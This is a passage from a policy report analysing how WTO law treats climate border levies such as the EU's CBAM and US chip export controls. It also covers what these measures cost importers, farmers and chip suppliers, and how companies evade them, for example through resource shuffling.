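Article XI does not cover taxes, so most members may tax an export that they may not withhold.

A government that breaks one of these promises can still win if it proves that an exception applies. Article XX covers environmental measures, among others, and Article XXI covers national security.

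### How the American shrimp ban failed and then passed

Two parts of Article XX matter for climate policy. Paragraph (b) covers measures necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health. Paragraph (g) covers measures relating to conserving exhaustible natural resources, provided the government also restricts production or consumption at home. The opening clause bars governments from applying such measures in ways that discriminate arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries with the same conditions, or that disguise a restriction on trade.

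The leading case on that clause is *US–Shrimp*. Sea turtles drown in shrimp nets, and American law required trawlers to fit a turtle excluder device, a trapdoor that lets turtles escape. It also banned shrimp from countries that American officials had not certified as protecting turtles. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained. In 1998 the Appellate Body, the WTO's standing court of appeal, agreed that turtles were an exhaustible natural resource and that the ban related to conserving them, but it found that the United States had discriminated unjustifiably in several ways:

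- It required other countries to adopt essentially the American programme, whatever their own conditions, and even turned away shrimp from boats that used the device if their country had no certificate.
- It gave some countries in the Caribbean and western Atlantic three years to adjust, and the complaining countries only four months.
- It negotiated a turtle treaty with countries in the Americas but made no comparable effort with the others.
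- Its officials gave applicants no hearing, no written reasons and no appeal.

The United States kept the ban but applied it differently. Officials began to accept any comparably effective programme, and to admit shrimp from boats with the device even if the boats' country had no certificate. American diplomats also tried to negotiate a turtle agreement for the Indian Ocean. Malaysia challenged the revised measure and lost in 2001, when the Appellate Body ruled that the United States had to negotiate in good faith but did not have to reach an agreement.

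The Appellate Body remarked that measures under Article XX commonly make market access depend on the exporting country's policies. A climate coalition can therefore pressure foreign governments without automatically breaking trade law.

### The palm oil rulings

The EU lets fuel suppliers count biofuels towards renewable energy targets. It decided to phase out this credit by 2030 for crops with a high risk of indirect land-use change, which happens when fuel crops take over farmland and farmers clear forest to replace it. A crop counted as high-risk if more than 10% of its expansion since 2008 had been onto land that stores a lot of carbon. The European Commission's original figures put that share at 45% for palm oil and 8% for soy, so the phase-out applied only to palm oil.

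Malaysia and Indonesia each brought a case against the EU over its palm oil rules. Mavroidis and Tarr write in *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* that the panel in the Indonesian case treated limits on greenhouse gas emissions as conservation of an exhaustible resource. This reading helps any climate measure because it brings carbon dioxide within Article XX(g). The EU nonetheless lost under the opening clause of Article XX, as the United States had in 1998. It had not reviewed its land-use data in time, and its rules for certifying low-risk palm oil had serious flaws, so producers who had cleared no forest had no reliable way to prove it.

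### How a carbon levy would fare

The CBAM probably breaks at least one of the basic duties. Panels judge whether goods are similar mainly by their physical properties, uses, tariff category and customers, but the CBAM can charge two identical steel bars differently because one came from a dirtier mill. The EU can reply that the charge only extends its domestic carbon price to imports. If a panel disagreed, the EU would need to justify the charge under Article XX.

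The EU has some strong arguments for its carbon charge on imports under the environmental exception. It restricts emissions at home through its own carbon market, and the palm oil ruling supports its aim. An importer can declare a plant's own verified emissions, much as American officials came to admit shrimp from individual boats. The charge is also reduced to match the free allowances that European mills receive, so importers don't pay for emissions those mills may release free.

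The levy's weakest point is that only a carbon price earns a deduction. Suppose two mills each emit two tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel. One pays a carbon tax of €20 per tonne of carbon dioxide, or €40 per tonne of steel. The other's government makes it install equipment that also costs €40 per tonne of steel and cuts its emissions to 1.5 tonnes. At the certificate price for early 2026, the full charge per tonne of steel would be about €111 for the taxed mill and €113 for the regulated one. Regulation therefore reduces the charge, but only by lowering emissions. If the same equipment had cut emissions by only 0.2 tonnes, the charge would be about €136, and the exporter would have a better argument that the EU ignores comparable efforts. Mavroidis and Tarr make a similar point about Bhutan, which has net-zero emissions and no carbon price.

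The high default values are also likely to be challenged. A clean plant can avoid them only if it can find and pay for an accredited verifier. After the palm oil cases, a panel would probably examine closely whether small foreign producers can do this in practice. The EU could lose on such details and still keep the levy, as the United States kept its shrimp ban.

### Why a uniform club tariff is harder to defend

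Nordhaus's tariff on all imports from non-members would break Article I, because it favours members, and usually Article II, because it exceeds agreed tariff ceilings. To use Article XX(g), the club would have to explain how a duty on shirts relates to conserving the climate. It could argue that the duty makes a government change its policy, and that the shrimp ban also targeted foreign governments' policies. But that ban covered only shrimp, the product whose harvest killed the turtles. No ruling has extended the exception to unrelated goods, and panels would have reason to hesitate, because the same argument would let any environmental goal justify a tariff on anything.

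The club's entry rule adds a second problem. It requires a minimum carbon price, whereas *US–Shrimp* favours accepting any policy that works as well.

Nordhaus proposed amending WTO law. Mavroidis and Tarr think this is hopeless, because the two amendments WTO members have passed each took about twenty years. They instead propose a redesigned club that could start under existing law. Members would commit to net-zero emissions by 2050, using any policies they chose. They would put high tariffs on non-members' carbon-intensive goods and a surcharge of up to 10% on nearly all of non-members' other goods. Poorer countries below certain emission thresholds could have until 2055.

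They believe a panel would uphold this club, though they acknowledge that it raises unsettled questions. Accepting any policy answers the main objection in *US–Shrimp*, and the tariffs on carbon-intensive goods have a plausible link to emissions, but the general surcharge has the same weakness as Nordhaus's tariff. In Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's model, club tariffs cut emissions far more than border taxes do, so trade law more readily permits the less effective instrument.

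No government challenged the ozone treaty's bans on trade with non-members, so there is no ruling on whether a treaty with very wide membership would get more lenient treatment.

### Russia's complaint against the CBAM

Russia requested WTO consultations with the EU over CBAM in May 2025. Squire Patton Boggs' legal summary, *Russia Brings WTO Claims Against CBAM and Other Countries Express Serious Concerns*, lists the reporting duties, the method of calculating emissions, the default values and the verification rules among Russia's targets. A November 2026 report by the Russian news agency Interfax, *Решетников сообщил об интересе участников ВТО к спору России с ЕС*, says that Russia invokes all four of the basic duties. Russia also argues that extra free allowances for some European industries are a prohibited subsidy.

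The EU refused to hold talks because of Russia's war against Ukraine, and in July 2026 it blocked the first request for a panel. WTO members set up a panel on 25 September. According to the Spanish news agency EFE's *La OMC crea un panel para dirimir la disputa UE-Rusia*, the EU said it would take part to show its support for the trading system.

Financial Express' *India joins Russia-EU CBAM dispute to protect exporers' interests* lists 18 governments that have reserved the right to be heard in the dispute, including India, China, Brazil and the United States. Russia's economy minister has put the number at more than 20 and cited it as a sign of concern about the levy. But reserving this right does not mean supporting Russia. The list includes Norway and Switzerland, which the CBAM exempts.

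Russia may be a poor test of how trade law treats other exporters. In *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (EEAS, 2026), the EU claims that it has in effect suspended its WTO obligations towards Russia to protect its essential security. If the EU defended the CBAM on those grounds, it might win without a clear ruling on whether the CBAM is lawful for steel from India or Brazil.

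A CBAM ruling is unlikely soon. In Ukraine's transit case against Russia, the report came out two years after the panel was created, and at that pace a ruling on CBAM would come in autumn 2028.

China may bring its own case. Xinhua's *China seeks public opinion on EU carbon border mechanism's impact on trade* (2026) reported that on 1 December 2026 China's commerce ministry asked the public whether the CBAM and its planned expansion break agreements between China and the EU. The domestic consultation runs until the end of the month, and China has not yet filed a WTO complaint.

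### When withholding an input needs the security exception

China cut its export quotas for rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, and the United States, the EU and Japan complained in 2012. China defended the quotas on environmental grounds, arguing under Article XX(g) that it was conserving a scarce resource. It lost in 2014 because the quotas served industrial policy and it had not put an equivalent burden on its own users. It dropped the quotas in January 2015.

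A state that withholds chips from one foreign country while its own companies buy freely would do no better under Article XX. It has to rely on Article XXI, which lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The action must relate to nuclear materials, relate to trade in arms or other goods that directly or indirectly supply a military, or be taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

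The United States holds that the words "which it considers" make the whole security exception self-judging, so a panel has nothing to decide once a government invokes it. *The conundrum of the essential security exception*, by the law firm Akin Gump, reports that most other members and every panel to consider the question disagree.

The first panel to rule on the security exception heard Ukraine's complaint that Russia had restricted the passage of Ukrainian goods through its territory by road and rail. The panel's report, WTO's *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019), treats whether there is a war or emergency as an objective question for the panel. An emergency includes armed conflict, latent conflict, and heightened tension or crisis. The government defines its own essential security interests, but it must do so in good faith and explain them more fully the further the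 situation is from war. It also decides what is necessary to protect those interests, as long as the measure is not an implausible way of doing so. Russia won easily because its conflict with Ukraine was well known.

The plausibility test is easy to pass, but a government can fail it. In 2020 a panel accepted that Saudi Arabia's break with Qatar was an emergency, and that the emergency justified keeping a Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers. But the panel found no connection between the emergency and Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute a pirate channel that was stealing the broadcaster's programmes.

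The United States lost at an earlier step. *The WTO Panel Report on Chinese Tariffs*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that in December 2022 panels in four cases, one brought by China, ruled that the 2018 American tariffs on steel and aluminium did not respond to an emergency in international relations. That month another panel ruled against an American requirement to label goods from Hong Kong as made in China. The United States had cited Beijing's crackdown there, but the panel thought an emergency had to involve a breakdown, or near-breakdown, in relations between states. Washington rejected the rulings, said it would keep the steel tariffs, and appealed.

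### Applying the security exception to chip controls

China requested WTO consultations over the American chip controls on 12 December 2022. It has since amended its complaint three times, most recently in January 2025, to cover newer rules. China says that Washington refuses licences for China by default while approving them by default for other countries, and that its rules compel other WTO members to follow. It also argues that the controls' real aim is to preserve an American technological lead, and quotes the statement of policy in the American law as evidence.

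Nobody has settled whether security export controls break basic GATT duties at all. In 1949 GATT members rejected Czechoslovakia's complaint about American export licensing by 17 votes to 1, with little legal reasoning. South Korea challenged Japanese controls on chipmaking chemicals in 2019 and withdrew the case in 2023, when relations improved. Jaffe (2026), in *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, thinks governments have left the question vague on purpose. He calls both the question of breach and the security defence "a surprisingly close call".

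The US controls look like a fairly clear breach of GATT Article XI, at least for chips that Washington presumes it will not license. In 1988 a GATT panel found that Japan had broken Article XI by taking up to three months to issue export licences for semiconductors, and refusing licences restricts trade far more than delaying them. Dutch and Japanese controls would be harder to challenge under Article I because they do not name China, although panels also look at how a measure works in practice. According to Ip, in *China seeks WTO review of chip export restrictions led by US*, China has asked the WTO to review the US, Dutch and Japanese restrictions.

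The defence's success is harder to predict. If a panel required a near-breakdown in relations, the United States would struggle to meet that standard, particularly after agreeing to let Nvidia sell China advanced chips in return for a fee. Kim (2025), in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, reads the rulings as limiting the exception to war or a complete severance of relations. That is stricter than the transit panel's definition, under which American officials could cite the tension over Taiwan.

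Restrictions on advanced chips might be easier to defend under the clause on goods that supply a military, which doesn't require an emergency. These chips can help design weapons and run military AI. But most buyers are civilian, and a panel would have to decide how indirect the military supply can be. Jaffe found only one detailed scholarly analysis of this clause since the recent rulings.

China has never asked for a panel, although it could have done so early in 2023. Its commerce ministry may see little to gain, since the United States told other governments in 2023 that the WTO cannot review national security issues. A strict ruling might also constrain China's own export controls on strategic materials. *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*, the US trade representative's page on the case, lists it as pending and records nothing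 after February 2023.

### What a government has to prove

| | Environmental exception | Security exception |
|---|---|---|
| Required circumstances | A genuine environmental aim | War, an emergency, nuclear materials or military supply |
| Link between measure and aim | Close, with restrictions at home under paragraph (g) | Not implausible |
| Treating one country worse | Only for reasons connected to the aim | Permissible |
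| Negotiation and fair hearings | A serious, even-handed effort | No such duty |
| Results in the cases above | The shrimp ban passed after changes; the palm oil rules and rare earth quotas failed | Russia won, Saudi Arabia won in part, the United States lost five times |

Under the environmental exception, a coalition can tax carbon at any time but has to justify its data, procedures and treatment of each exporter. To withhold chips under the security exception, it has to show that the circumstances are grave enough, but it may then single out one country and explain very little.

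### Rulings without an Appellate Body

The Appellate Body has not functioned since December 2019 because the United States blocks the appointment of new judges. It blocked them for the hundredth time on the day members created the CBAM panel. A government that loses before a panel can still appeal, but there are no judges to hear the case. Members cannot adopt the panel's report while the appeal is pending, so it never becomes binding and the winner gets no permission to retaliate.

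The United States appealed the 2022 rulings, and appealed again in February 2026 after a panel ruled on its clean-energy tax credits. The EU has used the same tactic. It announced an appeal in November 2025 in a dispute with Indonesia over steel duties, according to Bahamas Trade Info's *Panel report in frozen fries case* (2025).

The lack of a working WTO Appellate Body protects US chip controls more than it protects the EU's CBAM. The EU and China both belong to the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, whose members have agreed to let arbitrators hear appeals in disputes between them, so a Chinese complaint against the CBAM could reach a final ruling. The United States has not joined, so it could block a ruling against its chip controls by appealing. Russia's case against the CBAM could also stall unless Russia and the EU agreed on arbitration.

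The law also becomes less predictable when no court can reconcile panels that disagree, for instance about what counts as an emergency. Panels do not have to follow each other. The EU insisted in EEAS's *EU Statement at the Dispute Settlement Body Meeting, 28 August 2026* (2026) that a panel's reasoning in a dispute over fatty acid did not set a precedent.

Even a binding ruling may not change policy. The United States rewrote its shrimp rules and China dropped its rare earth quotas, but the EU, which accepted the palm oil reports without appeal, missed its deadline of 24 February 2026 and still has not complied. The Commission adopted amendments in April, but the European Parliament vetoed them in July. Indonesia has asked to suspend trade benefits worth $2.8 billion to $5.6 billion a year, and an arbitrator is deciding the amount, according to the trade newsletter World Trade Scanner. The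 United States went further with its steel tariffs, raising them to 50% in 2025.

These examples are too few to estimate a compliance rate. Governments also settle many disputes before a ruling, and some never file because they expect the other side to ignore the result. Retaliation is a weak remedy for a small country because a tariff on European machinery would mostly raise costs for its own factories.

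## Trade and company data: what members pay and why they defect

Trade restrictions also cost the countries that impose them, and a government can abandon a lawful measure because its own farmers or companies object. In the economic models, a large importer can gain as a whole by taxing imports, but the farmers who pay more for fertiliser do not receive the revenue.

### What EU buyers pay under the CBAM

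The EU collected no money from the CBAM in 2026 because the first certificates go on sale in February 2027, but importers still have to plan for the bill. SteelOrbis' *EU CBAM certificate price rises to €82.32 for Q3 2026* (2026) lists certificate prices of €75.36, €75.28 and €82.32 for the first three quarters of 2026. The Commission publishes each price after the quarter ends, so a company that imported steel in July did not learn its exact cost until October.

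European Business Magazine's *EU Carbon Border Tax Starts Charging Real Money* cites a Commission estimate that the CBAM will raise about €2.1 billion a year by 2030. That is less than 2% of the €111 billion of imports it now covers each year.

In 2026, importers pay only 2.5% of the full charge on goods whose emissions match the EU benchmark, but a far larger share on dirtier goods, such as most imported urea, a common nitrogen fertiliser. Irish Farmers Journal's *What is CBAM and how does it work* gives the example of a 5,000-tonne cargo of Algerian urea that emitted 1.42 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne. The importer subtracts 0.87 of those tonnes to match European free allowances and needs 2,750 certificates for the rest. At the third-quarter price, these cost about €226,000, or €45 per tonne of urea, which is 39% of the full charge. If the certificate price and the benchmark stayed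 the same, the charge would reach about €79 a tonne in 2030 and €117 in 2034, when the free allowances end.

European farmers may not pay this €45. Sandbag, a climate think tank, argues that European plants set the price of urea because they are the costliest ones needed to meet demand. Suppose such a plant needs €500 a tonne to break even, while an importer can deliver urea for €400. The levy raises the importer's cost to €445, still below €500, so the market price hardly moves and the importer or its foreign supplier earns less. Sandbag's *CBAM Fertiliser inflation* (2026) puts the likely price rise at €1.79 a tonne, which is the extra carbon cost to European plants as they lose 2.5% of their free allowances.

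If imports set the price instead, farmers pay the whole charge, even on European fertiliser. The producers' lobby Fertilizers Europe (2026) expects urea to rise by about €45 per tonne, or 8% of the price delivered to the farm. The farm lobby Copa Cogeca forecasts that fertiliser prices will rise by about 15% on average in 2026, costing farmers €820 million, according to Agriland's *Copa Cogeca*. Producers want to keep the levy and farmers want to suspend it, so each lobby has a reason to favour its own estimate.

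Urea prices rose from less than €500 a tonne in November 2025 to between €570 and €600 in the first two months of 2026, according to *Immediate suspension CBAM* (2026), a letter to EU governments. Even if buyers paid the full €45 levy, it would explain at most about two-thirds of that increase, and on Sandbag's estimate it would explain under 3%. The letter also attributes the rise to market uncertainty and the crisis in the Middle East. Importers had stocked up before the levy began in January, which distorted prices before and after that date. Comparing EU urea prices with those in Britain, which had no carbon levy in 2026, would remove most of the effect of gas prices and war.

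The cost to an average farm is modest. French wheat growers spend close to 14% of their budget on fertiliser, according to the price-reporting company Argus, so an 8% rise in its price adds about 1% to their costs. Most of the extra money would go to European fertiliser producers. The EU imports about 30% of the nitrogen fertiliser it uses. If the price of both imported and European fertiliser rose by €45 a tonne, farmers would pay €4,500 more for every 100 tonnes. Public budgets would receive €1,350 of this and European producers the other €3,150, minus a small increase in their own carbon costs.

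### Small importers and manufacturers

In the earlier steel example, the 2026 charge came to about €48 a tonne. A company importing 40 tonnes a year would owe less than €2,000, and collecting and verifying the emissions data could easily cost more than that. The Commission estimated that the 2025 exemption for imports of up to 50 tonnes would free about 182,000 importers, or 90% of the total, from this burden.

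Larger manufacturers in the EU complain instead that they pay carbon costs on their steel while foreign competitors can sell finished products in Europe without paying them. These costs are still small, but they will grow as free allowances disappear. A car containing a tonne of the steel in the example would cost €48 more to build.

The EU is responding by taxing more imports. SteelOrbis' *EU Council and Parliament reach agreement on CBAM extension* explains how the Commission chose the 417 products that the levy will cover from 2028. For each product, carbon costs must make up at least 5% of the product's cost, imports must supply at least 10% of the EU market, and production must emit at least 150,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The extension would raise the value of covered imports to €265 billion a year.

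It also moves the cost to the companies that buy those products. Silva (2026), in *European Council, Parliament provisionally agree CBAM downstream extension*, reports that makers of cars, car parts and farm machinery asked for a gradual start. They fear that suppliers will lack verified data, which would force importers to use default values. The EU marks up those defaults for steel and aluminium by 10% in 2026, 20% in 2027 and 30% in 2028, but for fertilisers by only 1%. Steelmakers want the EU to cover hundreds more products. Members' costs can therefore lead to a broader border levy as well as a weaker one.

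### Article 27a: an exit for members

EU countries cannot individually stop charging the levy, so those that want relief have to persuade the others. In January 2026 Austria, supported by France, Poland, Portugal, Italy, Belgium and Romania, called for an immediate suspension of the levy on fertilisers, according to Agence Europe's *Austria and other countries call for suspension of CBAM for fertilisers*.

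The Commission refused, but offered to suspend ordinary tariffs of 6.5% on urea and 5.5% on ammonia. It said this would "broadly offset" the levy's cost, according to Irish Farmers Journal's *Brussels suspends tariffs on some fertilisers to offset CBAM costs* (2026). On urea worth €500 a tonne, the tariff is €32.50, or about 70% of the €45 charge. Egypt, which supplies around a third of the EU's nitrogen fertiliser imports, already sells to the EU duty-free, so the offer did nothing for those imports. Keeping the carbon charge left importers with a reason to choose cleaner suppliers. France and other countries asked again in March, and the Commission resisted again.

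The wider dispute concerned Article 27a, a clause the Commission had proposed in December 2025 to let it remove a good from the CBAM in an emergency. A legal summary (Mondaq, 2026) describes how the Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament each changed the clause.

| Version | Trigger | Relief |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, December 2025 | Including the good causes severe harm to the internal market because of serious, unforeseen circumstances affecting prices | Removal from the CBAM until the circumstances pass |
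| Council, June 2026 | Prices rise by more than 50% for at least six months, leaving out the CBAM's own effect | Exemption for one year, or two at most |
| Parliament, September 2026 | Exceptional price disturbances cause severe harm | No exemption; the affected sectors receive the CBAM revenue from those goods |
| Provisional deal, December 2026 | Prices stay more than 62% above their five-year average for six months, leaving out the CBAM's own effect | Six months, renewable once, with a maximum of 12 months in ten years |

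If urea had averaged €400 a tonne over five years, the price before any carbon charge would have to stay above €648 for six months to trigger the exemption. Because the calculation leaves out the CBAM, no increase in the levy could trigger it, however much more farmers paid. The agreed clause protects buyers against shocks such as a war or a gas shortage, which the levy makes worse but does not cause.

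The Spanish farm lobby ASAJA calls the suspension clause practically unusable. In Agroinformacion's *Varapalo europeo*, it says that even the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz did not push prices past the threshold. The Commission must also find that farm subsidies and state aid are not enough, and weigh the damage a suspension would do to European producers. German fertiliser makers object that the levy could be suspended too easily. Industrieverband Agrar's *CBAM* argues that nobody will invest confidently in cleaner plants if politicians can suspend the levy under pressure.

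The farm lobby is probably right that the Commission will rarely use the clause, which makes the levy more credible to outsiders. At least seven governments spent most of a year seeking relief and got a clause that is very hard to use. But they were fighting over a charge of about €45 a tonne, which will more than double by 2034. The Council and Parliament have also yet to formally adopt the deal.

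### What chip controls cost American suppliers

The best-known estimate of the cost of chip controls comes from an *event study*, which measures how share prices react to news. In *Securing Technological Leadership*, a New York Fed study, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) examined American suppliers whose Chinese customers had come under US export controls. They used a standard statistical model to predict each supplier's share returns without the news, based on the returns of the wider market and of companies with similar characteristics. They attribute the difference between the actual and predicted returns to the controls.

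Suppose the model predicts that a company worth $40 billion will gain 1% over twenty days, but its shares fall by 1.5%. The gap is 2.5 percentage points, or $1 billion. The study's average loss was also 2.5%, and Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, puts the total at $130 billion across all the affected suppliers. With an average loss of $857 million, that is about 150 companies.

The short window separates the effect of the controls from the later AI boom fairly well, but less well from other news in the same twenty days, such as a tariff announcement that hurts companies with Chinese customers. The $130 billion also reflects what investors expected, including any fear of Chinese retaliation or stricter controls, and the companies may eventually lose more or less.

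Crosignani and colleagues also found lower profits, employment and bank lending at the affected suppliers, which struggled to find new customers in the United States or friendly countries. These findings agree with the share prices, but they come from restrictions on selected Chinese companies and may not apply to a ban on selling advanced chips to a whole country.

Some critics fear that lost sales will leave American companies with less money for research, making them less competitive and costing them more sales. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* reports that China bought 31.4% of the world's semiconductors in 2022 and that American companies supplied 53.4% of the Chinese market, so their sales to China made up about a sixth of world semiconductor sales. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) models what would happen to research and jobs if American chipmakers lost half or all of their Chinese revenue.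 These losses are hypothetical, so the model does not measure how much harm the controls have caused.

The evidence for a downward spiral is weak so far. CSIS points out that the suppliers in the New York Fed study kept their capital spending stable. This is only indirect evidence that the controls have not damaged innovation, because capital spending pays for buildings and machines, and the effects on research could take years to appear.

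### Lost sales during an AI boom

Company accounts give one fairly clear figure for the cost of export controls. In April 2025 the United States began requiring a licence to export the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with earlier American limits. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments it no longer needed. There was little demand for the chip outside China, so the new rule clearly caused the write-down.

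Sales are harder to interpret. China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 26% in the financial year that ended in January 2022 to 13% in the year that ended in January 2025, but Nvidia's sales there rose from $7.1 billion to $17.1 billion. The share fell because sales to AI companies elsewhere grew faster. If China had kept its 26% share and sales elsewhere had been the same, Nvidia would have sold about $41 billion of products there, $24 billion more than it did.

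But that $24 billion is a real loss only if Nvidia could have made the extra chips. If TSMC's factories were already full, each chip sold to China would have meant one fewer for an American customer, and the controls would have cost Nvidia almost nothing. Nvidia's accounts do not show whether TSMC had spare capacity. Beijing also caused part of the later loss, because Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20 after Washington allowed sales again in 2025.

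The toolmakers' figures moved in the opposite direction. China's share of ASML's revenue rose from 14% in 2022 to 36% in 2024. At Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest maker of chipmaking equipment, it rose from about a quarter in the year to March 2023 to 44% a year later. Chinese chipmakers were buying ahead of stricter rules, and much of the older equipment remained legal to sell. These peaks overstate normal Chinese demand, but the two companies had that much business at risk when Washington asked their governments for tighter controls. American exports of chipmaking equipment to China fell slightly from $6.4 billion in 2022 to $5.9 billion, according to research that CSIS cites.

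Tariffs complicate all figures from 2025 onwards. Researchers could separate the effect of tariffs by comparing controlled and uncontrolled products that face the same tariff and go to the same Chinese customers. This comparison would still miss customers that stop buying American products altogether because they fear future controls.

### The January 2026 licence rule

The United States then loosened its own controls on chip exports to China. On 15 January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that licences for certain chips would be refused with case-by-case review. The rule covers chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, provided they were already on sale in the United States.

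The exporter has to certify several things:

- Sales to China will not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity from chips for American customers.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- The Chinese buyer will screen its own customers to stop barred users from renting the chips.
- An independent American laboratory will test samples of the chips before export.

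If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could apply to send up to 500,000 to China, though the Bureau could refuse any application. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed a country such as India or Brazil only 50,000 chips through ordinary licences. The rule on H200 exports kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centres abroad, so a Chinese company may find it easier to get a licence for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Malaysia.

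The supply conditions in Washington's rule closely match what Nvidia loses by not selling chips to China. The rule blocks sales when chips are scarce and Nvidia can sell everything it makes elsewhere, but allows them when Nvidia has chips to spare and would otherwise lose revenue.

That pattern does not prove that Nvidia's losses caused the change. The Bureau said the rule would secure the benefits of American leadership in AI. The Treasury also stood to gain directly from the 25% fee on H200 sales, and Washington may have wanted something from Beijing in return, as it apparently did when it let H20 sales resume. Share prices and company accounts cannot show which of these motives mattered most.

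### Why allies hesitate to match American controls

The United States still wants its allies to withhold the machines China would need to make such chips itself. Park (2026) argues in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* that this costs some allied economies more than others and that the United States should offset the costs. When Japan restricted exports of chipmaking equipment in 2023, some Japanese policymakers and business leaders worried that China would retaliate and that companies with many Chinese customers would suffer.

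Losing half of its Chinese sales would have cut Nvidia's revenue by between 6% and 7%, based on China's share of its 2025 revenue. The same loss would have cut ASML's revenue by 18% and Tokyo Electron's by 22%, based on their 2024 shares. A Dutch or Japanese minister therefore has to ask a leading national company to give up a much larger share of its revenue than Nvidia would.

Park adds that mixed signals from Washington make allied cooperation harder to sustain, citing reports that the Trump administration was divided over whether Nvidia should keep selling chips designed for China. The January rule gives allied governments a reason to object, because Nvidia can now apply to sell China finished chips while Washington asks ASML not to sell it the machines. As with Toshiba Machine in the 1980s, restraint looks pointless when a competitor is selling, especially an American one.

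Compensation would be expensive. ASML's revenue from China was about €10 billion in 2024, and the company kept roughly half of its total revenue after paying to make and service its machines. Fully replacing its earnings from China would therefore cost around €5 billion a year for ASML alone, though this estimate is based on a year when its Chinese sales were unusually high.

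## Enforcement records: evasion of carbon levies and of chip controls

Companies can get around the rules even when every member government upholds them. The EU's carbon levy applies to goods that arrive openly. When a ship unloads steel at Antwerp, the importer declares the cargo, and customs officers can weigh it and ask where it came from. But they can't see how much carbon dioxide the mill released, so they depend on a figure someone else supplies.

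AI chips pose a different problem, because officials in Washington know what a chip can do but may have no idea where it is a year after Nvidia sold it. A data-centre GPU costs around $30,000, about as much as 40 tonnes of steel, but one person can carry it. The original sale is often lawful, and the breach happens one or two resales later, in a country where American officials cannot search warehouses.

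American prosecutors have brought cases over chip controls, but the CBAM has almost no enforcement record because importers don't have to file their first declarations until September 2027. So far, the evidence on carbon levy evasion consists of calculations and the loopholes that legislators have tried to close in advance.

### Sending Europe the clean steel

Suppose a company owns two steel plants that each make a million tonnes a year. The clean plant melts scrap and emits 0.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, while the dirty one burns coal and emits 2 tonnes. The company sells 500,000 tonnes a year to the EU and used to fill those orders equally from both plants, but now fills them all from the clean one. The table uses the certificate price for early 2026 and ignores free allowances.

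| | Orders split between the plants | Orders filled from the clean plant |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions from steel sold to the EU | 625,000 tonnes | 250,000 tonnes |
| CBAM charge | €47.1 million | €18.8 million |
| Emissions from steel sold elsewhere | 1,875,000 tonnes | 2,250,000 tonnes |
| Company's total emissions | 2,500,000 tonnes | 2,500,000 tonnes |

The company saves about €28 million a year by changing some delivery addresses. This practice, called resource shuffling, involves no false statement, so a verifier who visited both plants would approve every figure.

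How much shuffling a country can do depends on how much clean output it has compared with what it sells to the EU. China makes roughly a billion tonnes of steel a year, about a tenth of it in electric furnaces, and sells the EU only a few million tonnes. On those rough numbers, its existing electric furnaces could cover its EU sales many times over without anyone cutting emissions. Actual shuffling will be lower because electric furnaces don't make every grade of steel and many buyers have long contracts with particular mills. Measuring it would take several years of plant-level declarations, which do not exist yet.

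The EU could stop shuffling by charging every plant its country's average. The company in the example would then pay €47.1 million whichever plant it used. But the clean plant would be charged for dirtier plants' emissions, and neither plant could lower its bill much by cutting its own. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour identified the same weakness in the border taxes they modelled. Trade law is another reason to accept plant-level figures, since the United States successfully defended its shrimp ban partly by admitting shrimp from individual boats. The EU therefore has to tolerate some shuffling if it wants to reward cleaner plants, and its legislators have tried to define which shuffling they won't allow.

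The Council and the Parliament started from different definitions, according to Mondaq. The Council's definition covers producers that control several sites with very different emissions and deliberately export the cleanest part of their output to the EU. It exempts a producer that has a strategy for decarbonizing its other plants or already faces a carbon price comparable to the EU's. The Parliament's definition covers any reorganization of production or sales that redirects existing cleaner goods to the EU without new low-carbon capacity or a net cut in the producer's emissions.

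The two definitions differ most when the plants have separate owners. If a trader starts buying from the clean mill for Europe and from the dirty mill for everyone else, the Council's wording would not cover the change, because no producer controls both sites. The Parliament's wording might, but it could also cover a clean mill that won more European orders because its steel had become cheaper to import, which is the result a carbon levy should produce.

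Proving a company's purpose is hard, so the Council and the Parliament both wanted to shift the burden of proof for high-risk goods and countries. The Council's version would require importers to show that no harmful shuffling had taken place. The Parliament would have applied country-level default values to such goods from the start. Its criteria for high risk include a country's low-carbon capacity compared with its export volumes, a ratio that looks very lopsided for Chinese steel.

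### Finished goods and the December 2026 deal

An exporter can also avoid the levy by selling something made of steel instead of the steel itself. The CBAM covers few finished products, because their emissions are harder to work out. Suppose a foreign factory makes a filing cabinet from 50 kilograms of steel whose production released 100 kilograms of carbon dioxide. The EU would eventually charge about €7.50 on that steel if it were imported as sheet, but it charges nothing on the cabinet, so a European cabinet maker who imports the sheet has to absorb the difference.

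S&P Global's *EU institutions split on scope of CBAM expansion* (2026) puts EU imports of the finished goods under discussion at more than $255 billion in 2025. That is the size of the gap in the levy's coverage, not the amount of evasion, because most of the trade existed before the levy and would exist without it.

On 1 December 2026 the Council of the EU announced a provisional deal to extend the carbon border levy to 417 more products (*Carbon border adjustment mechanism*, 2026). According to Shah and Meijer, the extension would apply from 1 January 2028 to goods that have undergone only minor processing or assembly. The Commission had proposed about 180 products, the Council about 200 and the Parliament 457, so the result is close to the Parliament's list. The deal also gives the Commission ways to tighten enforcement against abusive practices. Cabinets that arrive in 2027 will still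 not be subject to the levy.

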